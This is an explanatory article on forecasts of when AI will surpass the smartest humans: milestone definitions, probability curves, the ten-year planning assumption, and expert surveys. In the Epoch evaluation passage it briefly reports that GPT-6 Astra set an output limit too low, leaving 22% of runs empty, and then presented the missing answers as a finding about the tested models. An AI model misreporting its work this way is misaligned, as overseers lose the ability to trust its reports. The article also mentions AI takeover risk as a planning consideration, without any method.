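# The ten-year assumption for AI surpassing the smartest humans: how such forecasts are made and how uncertain they are

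## What does it mean for AI to surpass the smartest humans?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long aimed to build machines that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Many arguments about the risks, economics and regulation of AI now rest on the assumption that AI will surpass the most capable humans in about ten years, which, counted from December 2026, means late 2036. This date is a working assumption for planning. Forecasters disagree with it in both directions, some by a few years and others by many decades.

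Forecasters disagree partly about how fast the technology will advance and, to a surprising degree, about what event they are forecasting. The phrase "surpass the smartest humans" leaves open which humans, at which tasks and at what cost, and different answers can change the forecast date by decades. Forecasters have therefore defined specific milestones, and they use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AI will reach one.

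### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined of the terms. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A 1997 definition from work on international security instead required the system to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

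Recent definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) require very different levels of ability. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the term for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. The entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), uses it for an AI as good as most experts at most of the intellectual work that can be done on a computer. The expert survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

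The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely drops the term for this reason and uses narrower ones. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. An AC could still be very bad at other work, such as law. The milestone matters to forecasters because AI companies depend on code, and an AI that writes it could bring the later milestones closer.

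A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make this concrete, the AI Futures Project imagines placing the system in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The system counts as TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. This test is arguably less demanding than the name suggests, since most remote jobs don't require the best person in the world.

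Surveys of AI researchers use two further milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury. A machine that reasoned better than every living physicist but could not wire a house would not meet either definition, nor would one that did everything well but cost twice as much as human workers. The two milestones are nearly the same, yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50%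 chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116, which suggests that a question's wording can greatly change the forecast.

Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project requires the gap between ASI and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If the best person in a field is one in a thousand, or about three standard deviations above the median, ASI would have to be about nine above it. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach that level. Genewein and colleagues instead compare ASI with organisations. Their ASI reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it finishes perhaps ten times faster.

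| Milestone | Range of tasks | Human standard | Does it mean "surpasses the smartest humans"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Coding at an AI company | The company's own engineers | No, too narrow |
| AGI, lower version | Most cognitive tasks | The median person | No, too low |
| AGI, higher version | Non-physical paid work | The 90th-percentile professional | Nearly |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The top experts in each field | Yes, the closest match |
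| ASI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Far above the best experts, or above large groups of them | Yes, by a wide margin |
| HLMI and FAOL | All tasks or all jobs, physical ones included | Human workers, on quality and on cost | Roughly, with robotics and price added |

The table runs roughly from easier to harder. An AC could arrive before or after an AI with the general competence of a median person. HLMI and FAOL belong on a separate scale because they require capable robots and low prices, and a system could be superintelligent at desk work without either. But "human workers" need not mean the best ones, so in that respect HLMI may be a lower bar than TED-AI.

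### Which humans?

A forecaster who uses TED-AI defines the crossing point, the date when AI first outperforms the best humans on a stated range of tasks, more precisely than most people do. The word "best" is still somewhat ambiguous.

The TED-AI standard compares an AI with the best person in each field. No individual could meet it, since a great physicist is usually unexceptional at law. Surpassing the best single person is much easier. An AI with good professional knowledge of two hundred subjects might outperform any one human across the whole range while doing worse than the specialist in each subject. Surpassing all humans together is harder than either, because people working in laboratories, companies and research fields achieve things none of them could alone.

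AI systems can be copied, which complicates comparing them with humans. Genewein and colleagues point out that one AI system may consist of millions of instances running in parallel. An AI that only matches one good engineer might get more done than an engineering firm if its owner runs ten thousand copies.

The human standard rises as tools improve, because people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. They also consider a stricter standard, under which AI has reached ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to the result. They don't use this standard, partly because humans helped by AI might keep contributing something for a long time.

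### What AI can do in December 2026

This matters mainly because AI improves unevenly, rather than passing every human standard within a year or so. Years ago, programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, were superhuman at one task and useless at all others. Today's general models can attempt nearly anything on a computer, but their abilities remain "jagged", meaning far above people's at some tasks and below them at others.

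AI's strongest results have been in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, by proving that a flow under an outside force can break down in finite time. The company wrote the results out fully in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community checked and certified it the next day (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

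Claude's share of the credit for the Riemann proof is harder to determine. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months of expert guidance. According to Torres, most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from single prompts. Those results are arguably better evidence of what *unaided* machines can do, which is what the definition of HLMI concerns, although the Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem.

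The best models still fall short on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own institute, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and graded them as they would an employee. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, a failing grade because a manager would have sent back every one of those tasks. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at anything involving judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models under test. However, the institute had already dropped making basic charts from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and its staff now partly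 automate that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met Epoch's employee standard, though they lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score.

AI lags behind human professionals on freelance work, but the gap can shrink quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects, which took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the current figure is probably higher.

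Mollick's experience with Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates the remaining weakness. He asked it to start a business that would need twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students, though he stopped before finding out whether it could run the company. He also had it rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He and other AI systems found no major errors in the result, but the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the second was a children's game with bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after being told about it.

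He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Two months earlier, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had said AGI was here. Someone at Epoch could reasonably reply that no model yet does the job of a junior colleague. They are all judging much the same models, and much of their disagreement is about what "AGI" means.

AI may surpass the smartest humans in different fields over a stretch of years, and in parts of mathematics this may already have begun. A forecaster who requires AI to surpass them in every field will name a much later date than one who requires only most fields, and the last field could be one that depends on taste or on dealing with people.

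### A timeline is a curve

Even with the milestone fixed, a forecast is better stated as a full timeline, which gives the probability that the milestone will have been reached by each year, than as a single date. Plotted over time, these probabilities form a cumulative curve, which can only rise or stay level.

In December 2026, a hypothetical forecaster might give TED-AI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2034 and 75% by the end of 2048. The median is the year at 50%, here 2034. The 25th and 75th percentiles are 2029 and 2048.

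Three points do not fix a whole curve, so something has to fill the gaps. Grace and colleagues face the same problem: each researcher in their survey gives three pairs of year and probability, and they fit a smooth curve to them. For the invented forecaster a lognormal curve works well. It treats "so many times sooner" and "so many times later" as equally likely. The median wait is 8 years, the early point of 3 years is 2.7 times shorter, and the late point of 22 years is 2.75 times longer, which is almost perfectly balanced. The formula is

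P(arrival within *t* years) = Φ( ln(*t* / 8) / 1.48 )

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell-shaped distribution and 1.48 sets the spread.

| By the end of | Years from now | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 8% |
| 2028 | 2 | 17% |
| 2029 | 3 | 25% |
| 2030 | 4 | 32% |
| 2034 | 8 | 50% |
| 2036 | 10 | 56% |
| 2048 | 22 | 75% |
| 2049 | 23 | 76% |
| 2080 | 54 | 90% |
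| 2100 | 74 | 93% |

Journalists could summarise this forecaster's view in several correct ways. One could report the median, eight years. Another could report ten years, as a round number for the time within which arrival is more likely than not (56%). A third could write "probably before 2050" (76%). In print, these would look like the views of an optimist, a moderate and a sceptic who disagree. A fourth journalist could correctly report that the forecaster sees a 44% chance of waiting more than ten years.

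The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028 on this curve, when the cumulative probability rises fastest, by about 9 points. People sometimes quote a mode as "when I expect it", though here it has a better than 90% chance of being wrong. The average wait is about 24 years, three times the median, because a small chance of very late arrival pulls it up. If the forecaster left any probability for "never", the average would be infinite. This is why forecasters mostly quote medians.

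Most AI timelines have a long right tail, a stretch of low probability reaching far into the future, because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive any number of years later. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts tend to be early, wrote at the end of 2025 that he saw about a 9% chance of events taking off within a year, but still a 6% chance that there would be no AGI in 2050.

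Published forecasts can also depend on a condition that later accounts omit. In spring 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. Those years assume that a majority of the panel will judge AGI to have arrived before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though this is a rough calculation because the figures are medians of separate answers. The chance of AGI then reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, later than the survey's median of 2050.

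## Why plan around ten years?

Planning directly from a probability curve is hard. A government deciding whether to start an eight-year research programme, or a student deciding whether to begin a doctorate, usually wants a single horizon, and people who plan for advanced AI often choose about ten years. No single document seems to have established that figure, and people use it to mean quite different things.

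### How people have used the figure

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. In it, three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it was "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. That is a weak claim, because someone could call the event conceivable whether they gave it a 5% chance or a 50% chance. To govern such AI, the three proposed coordination among the leading developers, perhaps through an agreement on how fast AI capabilities may grow each year, and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. One could support both proposals without thinking that such AI is likely by 2033.

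A sceptical newsletter article, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence*, presented the possibility as a fixed period in its subtitle, "OpenAI Says We Have 10 Years to Prepare". The subtitle suggests that nothing will happen for ten years, but OpenAI's sentence allows for arrival in two. Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, was about as cautious as OpenAI. It wrote that AI's impact might match that of the industrial revolution and could start to arrive "perhaps in the coming decade", but added that almost everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong.

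The philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper says there is a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade, and MacAskill and his co-author consider that chance large enough to plan for. They think AI will probably match the combined research effort of all human researchers within two decades. The paper's best-known phrase, "a century in a decade", refers to a different ten years, which begin once AI can replace human researchers. AI could then produce a hundred years of technological progress in ten years or less. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI in three or five years.

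In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The ten-year timeline appears only in an introductory note, which says that many of the top AI developers openly aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". The demand itself has no date, so someone who thinks the companies will fail for fifty years could still sign without contradiction.

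In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, whose milestones the previous section described, had proposed an international deal to delay superintelligence to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the proposal's six authors, wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so" when it might otherwise take a single year. He wouldn't need to propose a decade as a policy target if he expected development to take that long anyway.

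People used to call ten years a short timeline for advanced AI and now call it a long one, according to Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. In "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an April 2025 essay in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, she recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no sign of it in the next 30. By the time she wrote the essay, many proponents of long timelines were themselves saying 10 or 20 years.

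| Source and date | What might happen | Role of the ten years | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | AI exceeds experts in most domains | Possibility | 2033 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, March 2025 | AI becomes far smarter than humans | Possibility, used for planning | 2035 |
| Toner, April 2025 | AI reaches human level | Label for a "long" timeline | 2035 to 2045 |
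| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Companies build superintelligence | The companies' goal | 2035 |
| AI Futures Project, in Axios, July 2026 | Superintelligence arrives slowly | Policy target | 2040, as stated |

None of these is a prediction that AI will probably surpass the smartest humans in about ten years. The philosopher Toby Ord comes closer in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. His median is 2038, about twelve years away, for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. But his 80% range is 3 to 100 years, and the essay is largely an argument against planning on the median.

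### The case for ten years

A ten-year assumption falls between the dates that AI company leaders give, some of which are before 2030, and the medians of expert surveys, such as 2050 for AGI. If a planner uses 3 years for the leaders' dates and 24 for the surveys, the average is 13.5 years. The geometric mean, which treats "twice as long" and "half as long" as equal errors, is about 8.5 years. Ten is a reasonable round number for either average.

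Company leaders and survey respondents often have different milestones in mind, so the midpoint between their dates doesn't estimate when either milestone will be reached. Even when they mean the same milestone, they may disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach it. It could be a few years away if they are and several decades away if they aren't, so ten years would be a compromise that neither side expects to be right.

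A writer may also choose ten years to concede ground to sceptics. Someone who privately expects AI to surpass the smartest humans in five years can argue from ten, so that a reader who finds five absurd will still follow the argument. This is sensible, but it is a concession only to readers who expect AI within a couple of decades or so, and to anyone else ten years is a bold claim. People now offer 2036, ten years away, as the cautious assumption. Toner mentions a 2016 blog post that used 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by that year, and the blog Cold Takes later acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supported even "at least a 10% chance".

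Whether ten years sounds modest depends on the audience. Replying to a forum post of Toner's essay, one reader objected that timelines had shortened only among people in tech circles. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them, and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader thought the physicists might know too little about AI, but also that AI researchers might know too little about physics. People also disagree about whether much shorter forecasts are modest. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, asked how the project could consider its position conservative while believing that an AI takeover could end the world in 2028.

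A more practical reason is that serious preparation takes roughly ten years. MacAskill and his co-author point out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. Political terms also last years, so voters may choose now who will be in charge when the AI arrives. Rules can last much longer than their drafters expect. The last significant international agreement on outer space, for example, stayed practically unchanged for nearly 60 years. On a smaller scale, Ord says a book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, writing, waiting for the publisher, and a year or more for people to read it. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

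However, the time a project needs is not evidence of the time available. A town may need ten years to build a sea wall, but the flood could come sooner. A planner who picks ten years because it suits the planned institutions may come to believe the forecast for the same reason.

A better version of this argument is that a ten-year scenario deserves attention because a lot depends on what people do in it. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate that, if AI does not take over, the future is worth 30–50% more with a 2035 date than with a 2027 date, mainly because a very early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On the same assumption, they estimate that it is worth 55–90% more with a 2035 date than with a 2045 date, mainly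 because they expect authoritarian governments to have gained influence by 2045. An AI takeover would therefore mean losing more in the 2035 scenario than in the other two.

They published this as a rough note and say they are not confident in it. The ranges depend on guesses about world politics two decades ahead, so I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

 

The most probable date for AI to surpass the smartest humans may not be the most useful one to plan for, because how much good a plan can do depends on when that happens.

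### Does less warning strengthen the argument?

Someone who assumes that AI will surpass the smartest humans in ten years can add that their conclusion would hold even more strongly if it happened sooner. This is usually right for conclusions about urgency. If it would be reckless to do nothing about a danger for ten years, it would be at least as reckless to do nothing when only three remain. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that humanity should react soon, whether smarter-than-human AI takes another ten years or a breakthrough comes tomorrow.

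*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related argument that doesn't depend on a date: much of the preparation would cost little if it proved unnecessary, and by the time anyone is certain it is needed, it will be too late to prepare. This is persuasive for cheap measures, such as training civil servants to use AI, but weaker for expensive ones. A long halt to AI development would sacrifice large benefits if the danger were still forty years away, so its supporters need some view about when the danger will arrive.

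The argument from less warning supports doing something to prepare, but it fails as an argument for a particular plan. Suppose a ministry assumes ten years and decides to train AI safety researchers, which will take eight. If the assumption is right, the researchers get two years of useful work. If AI arrives in three years, they will still be students, and the money would have done more good spent on almost anything else.

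An argument for acting now is easily mistaken for an argument for funding a particular programme now, but the value of some programmes depends on when AI arrives. Delaney's essay on AI safety priorities, *What timelines to act on*, sorts work by when it pays off. Policy work inside AI companies can matter even if very little time remains, work on United States government policy matters on nearly any timeline, and building a community of researchers suits medium and long ones. MacAskill and Taylor add that supporting a candidate for a junior political office makes more sense if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, since the candidate needs time to rise. Detailed plans that rely on today's safety techniques are worth most if it arrives by 2027.

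A simple way to check a recommendation is to replace ten years with three, then with twenty-five, and see whether it still makes sense. "Governments should know what the leading AI companies are building" passes easily, but "Governments should found a university department" fails.

### Anchoring and moving deadlines

A figure can pull readers' estimates towards it even when the writer adopts it only for the sake of argument, which psychologists call anchoring. A single figure also makes the date sound more precise than it is. Ord thinks that almost everyone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean roughly "between 3 and 5 years", and that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

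Ord illustrates the problem with Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI. He reads it as implying a 28% chance of arrival during the current United States presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, and Ord worries that the public may dismiss its authors once 2027 has passed. People who now say "ten years" without qualification could face the same reaction in 2036.

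It seems right that planners need some number, and that readers who get none will fall back on their own, which may be "not in our lifetimes". But that doesn't justify giving the number alone, because a writer can add a range in a few words.

A ten-year horizon also moves later if it is always counted from the present. Ten years from May 2023 is 2033, and ten years from December 2026 is 2036. A ministry that accepted the horizon in 2023 and started an eight-year programme at once would finish in 2031, two years before the 2033 deadline. If it waited until now to start, it would finish in late 2034, more than a year after that deadline. But if it counts ten years again from today, it appears to have two years to spare, and it could keep recounting and delaying the programme indefinitely.

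A forecaster may have good reasons to keep saying "ten years", since that forecast can stay the same for a while without being wrong. A planner has less excuse, because the remaining work does not shrink when the deadline moves. Planners can avoid this problem by writing down a calendar year. The 2016 post's date of 2036 was twenty years away at the time and is ten years away now, so anyone who planned around it can see how much time they have used. They can still change the year because of new evidence, though not just because time has passed, as long as they record the change and the reason for it.

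### Planning when the date is uncertain

An invented example shows how much a single figure can hide. A planner thinks that AI will surpass the smartest humans in 3 years with a probability of 35%, in 10 years with a probability of 35% and in 25 years with a probability of 30%. The mean wait is

0.35 × 3 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.30 × 25 = 12.05 years

and the median is 10. By either figure, a plan that will be ready in year 8 has time to spare. Yet in 35% of cases it comes too late, by five years. In another 30% it is ready 17 years early.

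A plan with a 35% chance of being too late can still be worth pursuing. Ord now thinks he gave too much weight to his earlier argument that there was no time to write another book. He sees only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within the five years a book needs, which leaves the project with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The invented planner's eight-year plan keeps 65%, so it is still the better choice on average if, without that risk, it would be more than about one and a half times as good as the best quick alternative.

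Planners can often do some of each. Suppose a government can spend its budget on emergency measures ready in year 2, on a strong institution ready in year 8, or on a smaller version of both. The table gives the share of possible harm each choice would prevent, again with invented numbers.

| Choice | AI arrives in year 3 | Year 10 | Year 25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
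| Strong institution | 0% | 90% | 90% | 58.5% |
| Half the budget on each | 30% | 85% | 85% | 65.75% |

A planner who assumed exactly ten years would choose the institution and have a 35% chance of being completely unprepared. Splitting the budget loses 5 points in the later cases and gains 30 in the earliest one. Splitting does better overall here because the first half of each budget achieves more than the second half, which is common but not guaranteed.

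The averages also treat the harm as equally large whenever AI arrives. It may well be larger if AI arrives early, since fewer safeguards will be in place. MacAskill and Taylor expect a higher risk of AI takeover if it does. If three times as much were at stake in year 3 as in the later years, the emergency measures alone would do better than the institution alone, though the split would still do better than either.

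When a planner can choose how soon to be ready, the unequal costs of being early and late lead to a rule. Suppose each year of being late costs *k* times as much as each year of being early. Moving the target date forward by a little saves *k* units in the cases where AI has already arrived by then, and wastes one unit in the cases where it hasn't. The two balance when

P(AI has arrived by the target date) = 1 / (1 + *k*)

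If being early and being late are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the planner should aim for the median. If being late is three times as bad, the planner should aim for the date by which such AI has a 25% chance of arriving. For the hypothetical forecaster in the previous section, this moves the target from 8 years away to 3, even though the forecast is the same.

Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, which in this formula means that being late is about 2.3 times as bad as being early. The essay chooses that percentile by informally weighing several considerations, including that it is easier to switch from a short plan to a long one than the reverse. A planner who finds that AI is coming later than expected has time to think again. There are exceptions, such as building a community of researchers, which nobody can rush at the end.

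The formula assumes that harm grows steadily with each year of delay, but a safeguard that is a month late may be as useless as one that is ten years late. Planning for too early a date also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, it may come from different companies, using different technology, under a president nobody can now predict, so a plan that closely fits today's world may no longer fit. People may also have stopped listening to those who have warned of imminent danger for nine years. Ord thinks that governments and most of society do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while the specialists who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more.

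Different people can therefore reasonably plan for different dates. Delaney thinks staff at the leading AI companies should focus on very short timelines and secondary-school pupils on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

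## What do surveys of researchers and forecasters say?

Surveys are the simplest way to get a probability that AI will surpass the smartest humans within ten years, and recent ones imply from about 10% to well over 50%. Much of this range comes from differences in who answered and which milestone they had in mind, but rewording a question can by itself shift the forecast date by decades.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

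The 2050 median for AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Roughly once a month, the Institute sends new questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments. Because it surveys the same panel repeatedly, the Institute can see whether people change their minds.

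That median comes from the panel's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Experts and superforecasters both gave that an 80% chance, but the superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

Without that condition, the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A lognormal curve through their 25% and 50% points, multiplied by 80%, gives roughly a 14% chance by the end of 2036, when the ten years in the assumption end. On these figures, arrival within ten years is quite possible but unlikely.

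The experts were forecasting the opinion of a majority of LEAP's panellists. Panellists might be too slow or too quick to agree that AGI exists, and nobody knows who will be on the panel in 2050. The Institute also describes the milestone in two ways. The main definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote to the announcement requires it to outperform "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's definition is closer to surpassing the smartest humans, so anyone who answered with it in mind should have named a later year.

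Another LEAP question does not use the term AGI. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. For AI in 2040, the experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore saw a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is higher than the 20% for AGI by 2039. Some of them may think that AI can transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI. The two figures are also not fully comparable, since the 35% is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the 20% comes from medians.

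The Institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose by 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These average changes are small, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

The panel's dates may be too late. Its members also forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasters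 had also underestimated AI progress over 18 months, and that superforecasters did so by more than AI experts. However, underestimating progress in 2026 doesn't mean that the panel is wrong about 2050.

### AI researchers since 2012

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence. It defined this more loosely than later surveys did, as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching it by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. More than a decade later, LEAP's experts chose much the same period for a similar milestone, so the expected wait has become shorter.

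The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, the project has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, as its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* explains. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round. The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

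| Survey | Respondents | HLMI (all tasks) | Years away | FAOL (all jobs) | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022. The first report on the later round, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), gave a preliminary date of 2059 and described the timeline as about eight years shorter, but six of those years were the time that had passed between the surveys. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier.

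The dates for full automation of labour look especially rough. In 2016 the median researcher expected a 10% chance of it within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200 years. People who give such round numbers probably mean something like "not for several generations". Over the next seven years, the researchers' combined date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, so the exact year means little.

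AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and announced the results with the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests the forecast dates have moved earlier again.

Some researchers in the 2023 survey gave a probability of HLMI within ten years, meaning by 2033, which bears more directly on the ten-year assumption than the median dates do. Their median answer was 10%, and a minority who gave much higher figures raised the mean to 18%. The combined forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives 22% by 2033 and 28% by 2036. These figures are higher partly because the combined forecast also includes researchers who answered a different form of the question, which produces earlier dates.

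Grace and colleagues also asked the same researchers about 39 specific tasks, such as building a payment processing website from scratch or writing a song that listeners could not tell from one by a hit artist. For 33 of the tasks, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do them within ten years. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so its date depends on the last and hardest ones. The researchers expected AI to take longest to do tasks like wiring a house, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres, the Lean community certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about three years after the survey.

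Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines less directly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years the researchers gave for HLMI. This method assumes a constant pace, but 60% of the researchers said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said that it had been faster in the first. That suggests that 19 years is slightly too long, although reaching human level in one's own area is easier than reaching it in every area.

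AI could surpass human workers by only a small margin. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within thirty years. The researchers' 2047 date for HLMI is therefore too early to use as their date for superintelligence.

### How wording changes the date

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is hard to defend as a considered opinion. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job. Full automation of labour should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it more than sixty years later in all three surveys.

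Different groups answered the two questions, 1,714 researchers for tasks and 774 for jobs, so no individual had to notice the contradiction. Before giving a date for all jobs, researchers also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just imagined a job that might last until 2150 is unlikely to say that all jobs could go by 2050. Researchers answered the question about tasks without these steps, and they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may have encouraged earlier dates. Grace and colleagues do not know which difference matters most. If the two questions describe the same event, as they nearly do, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of a question rather than its substance.

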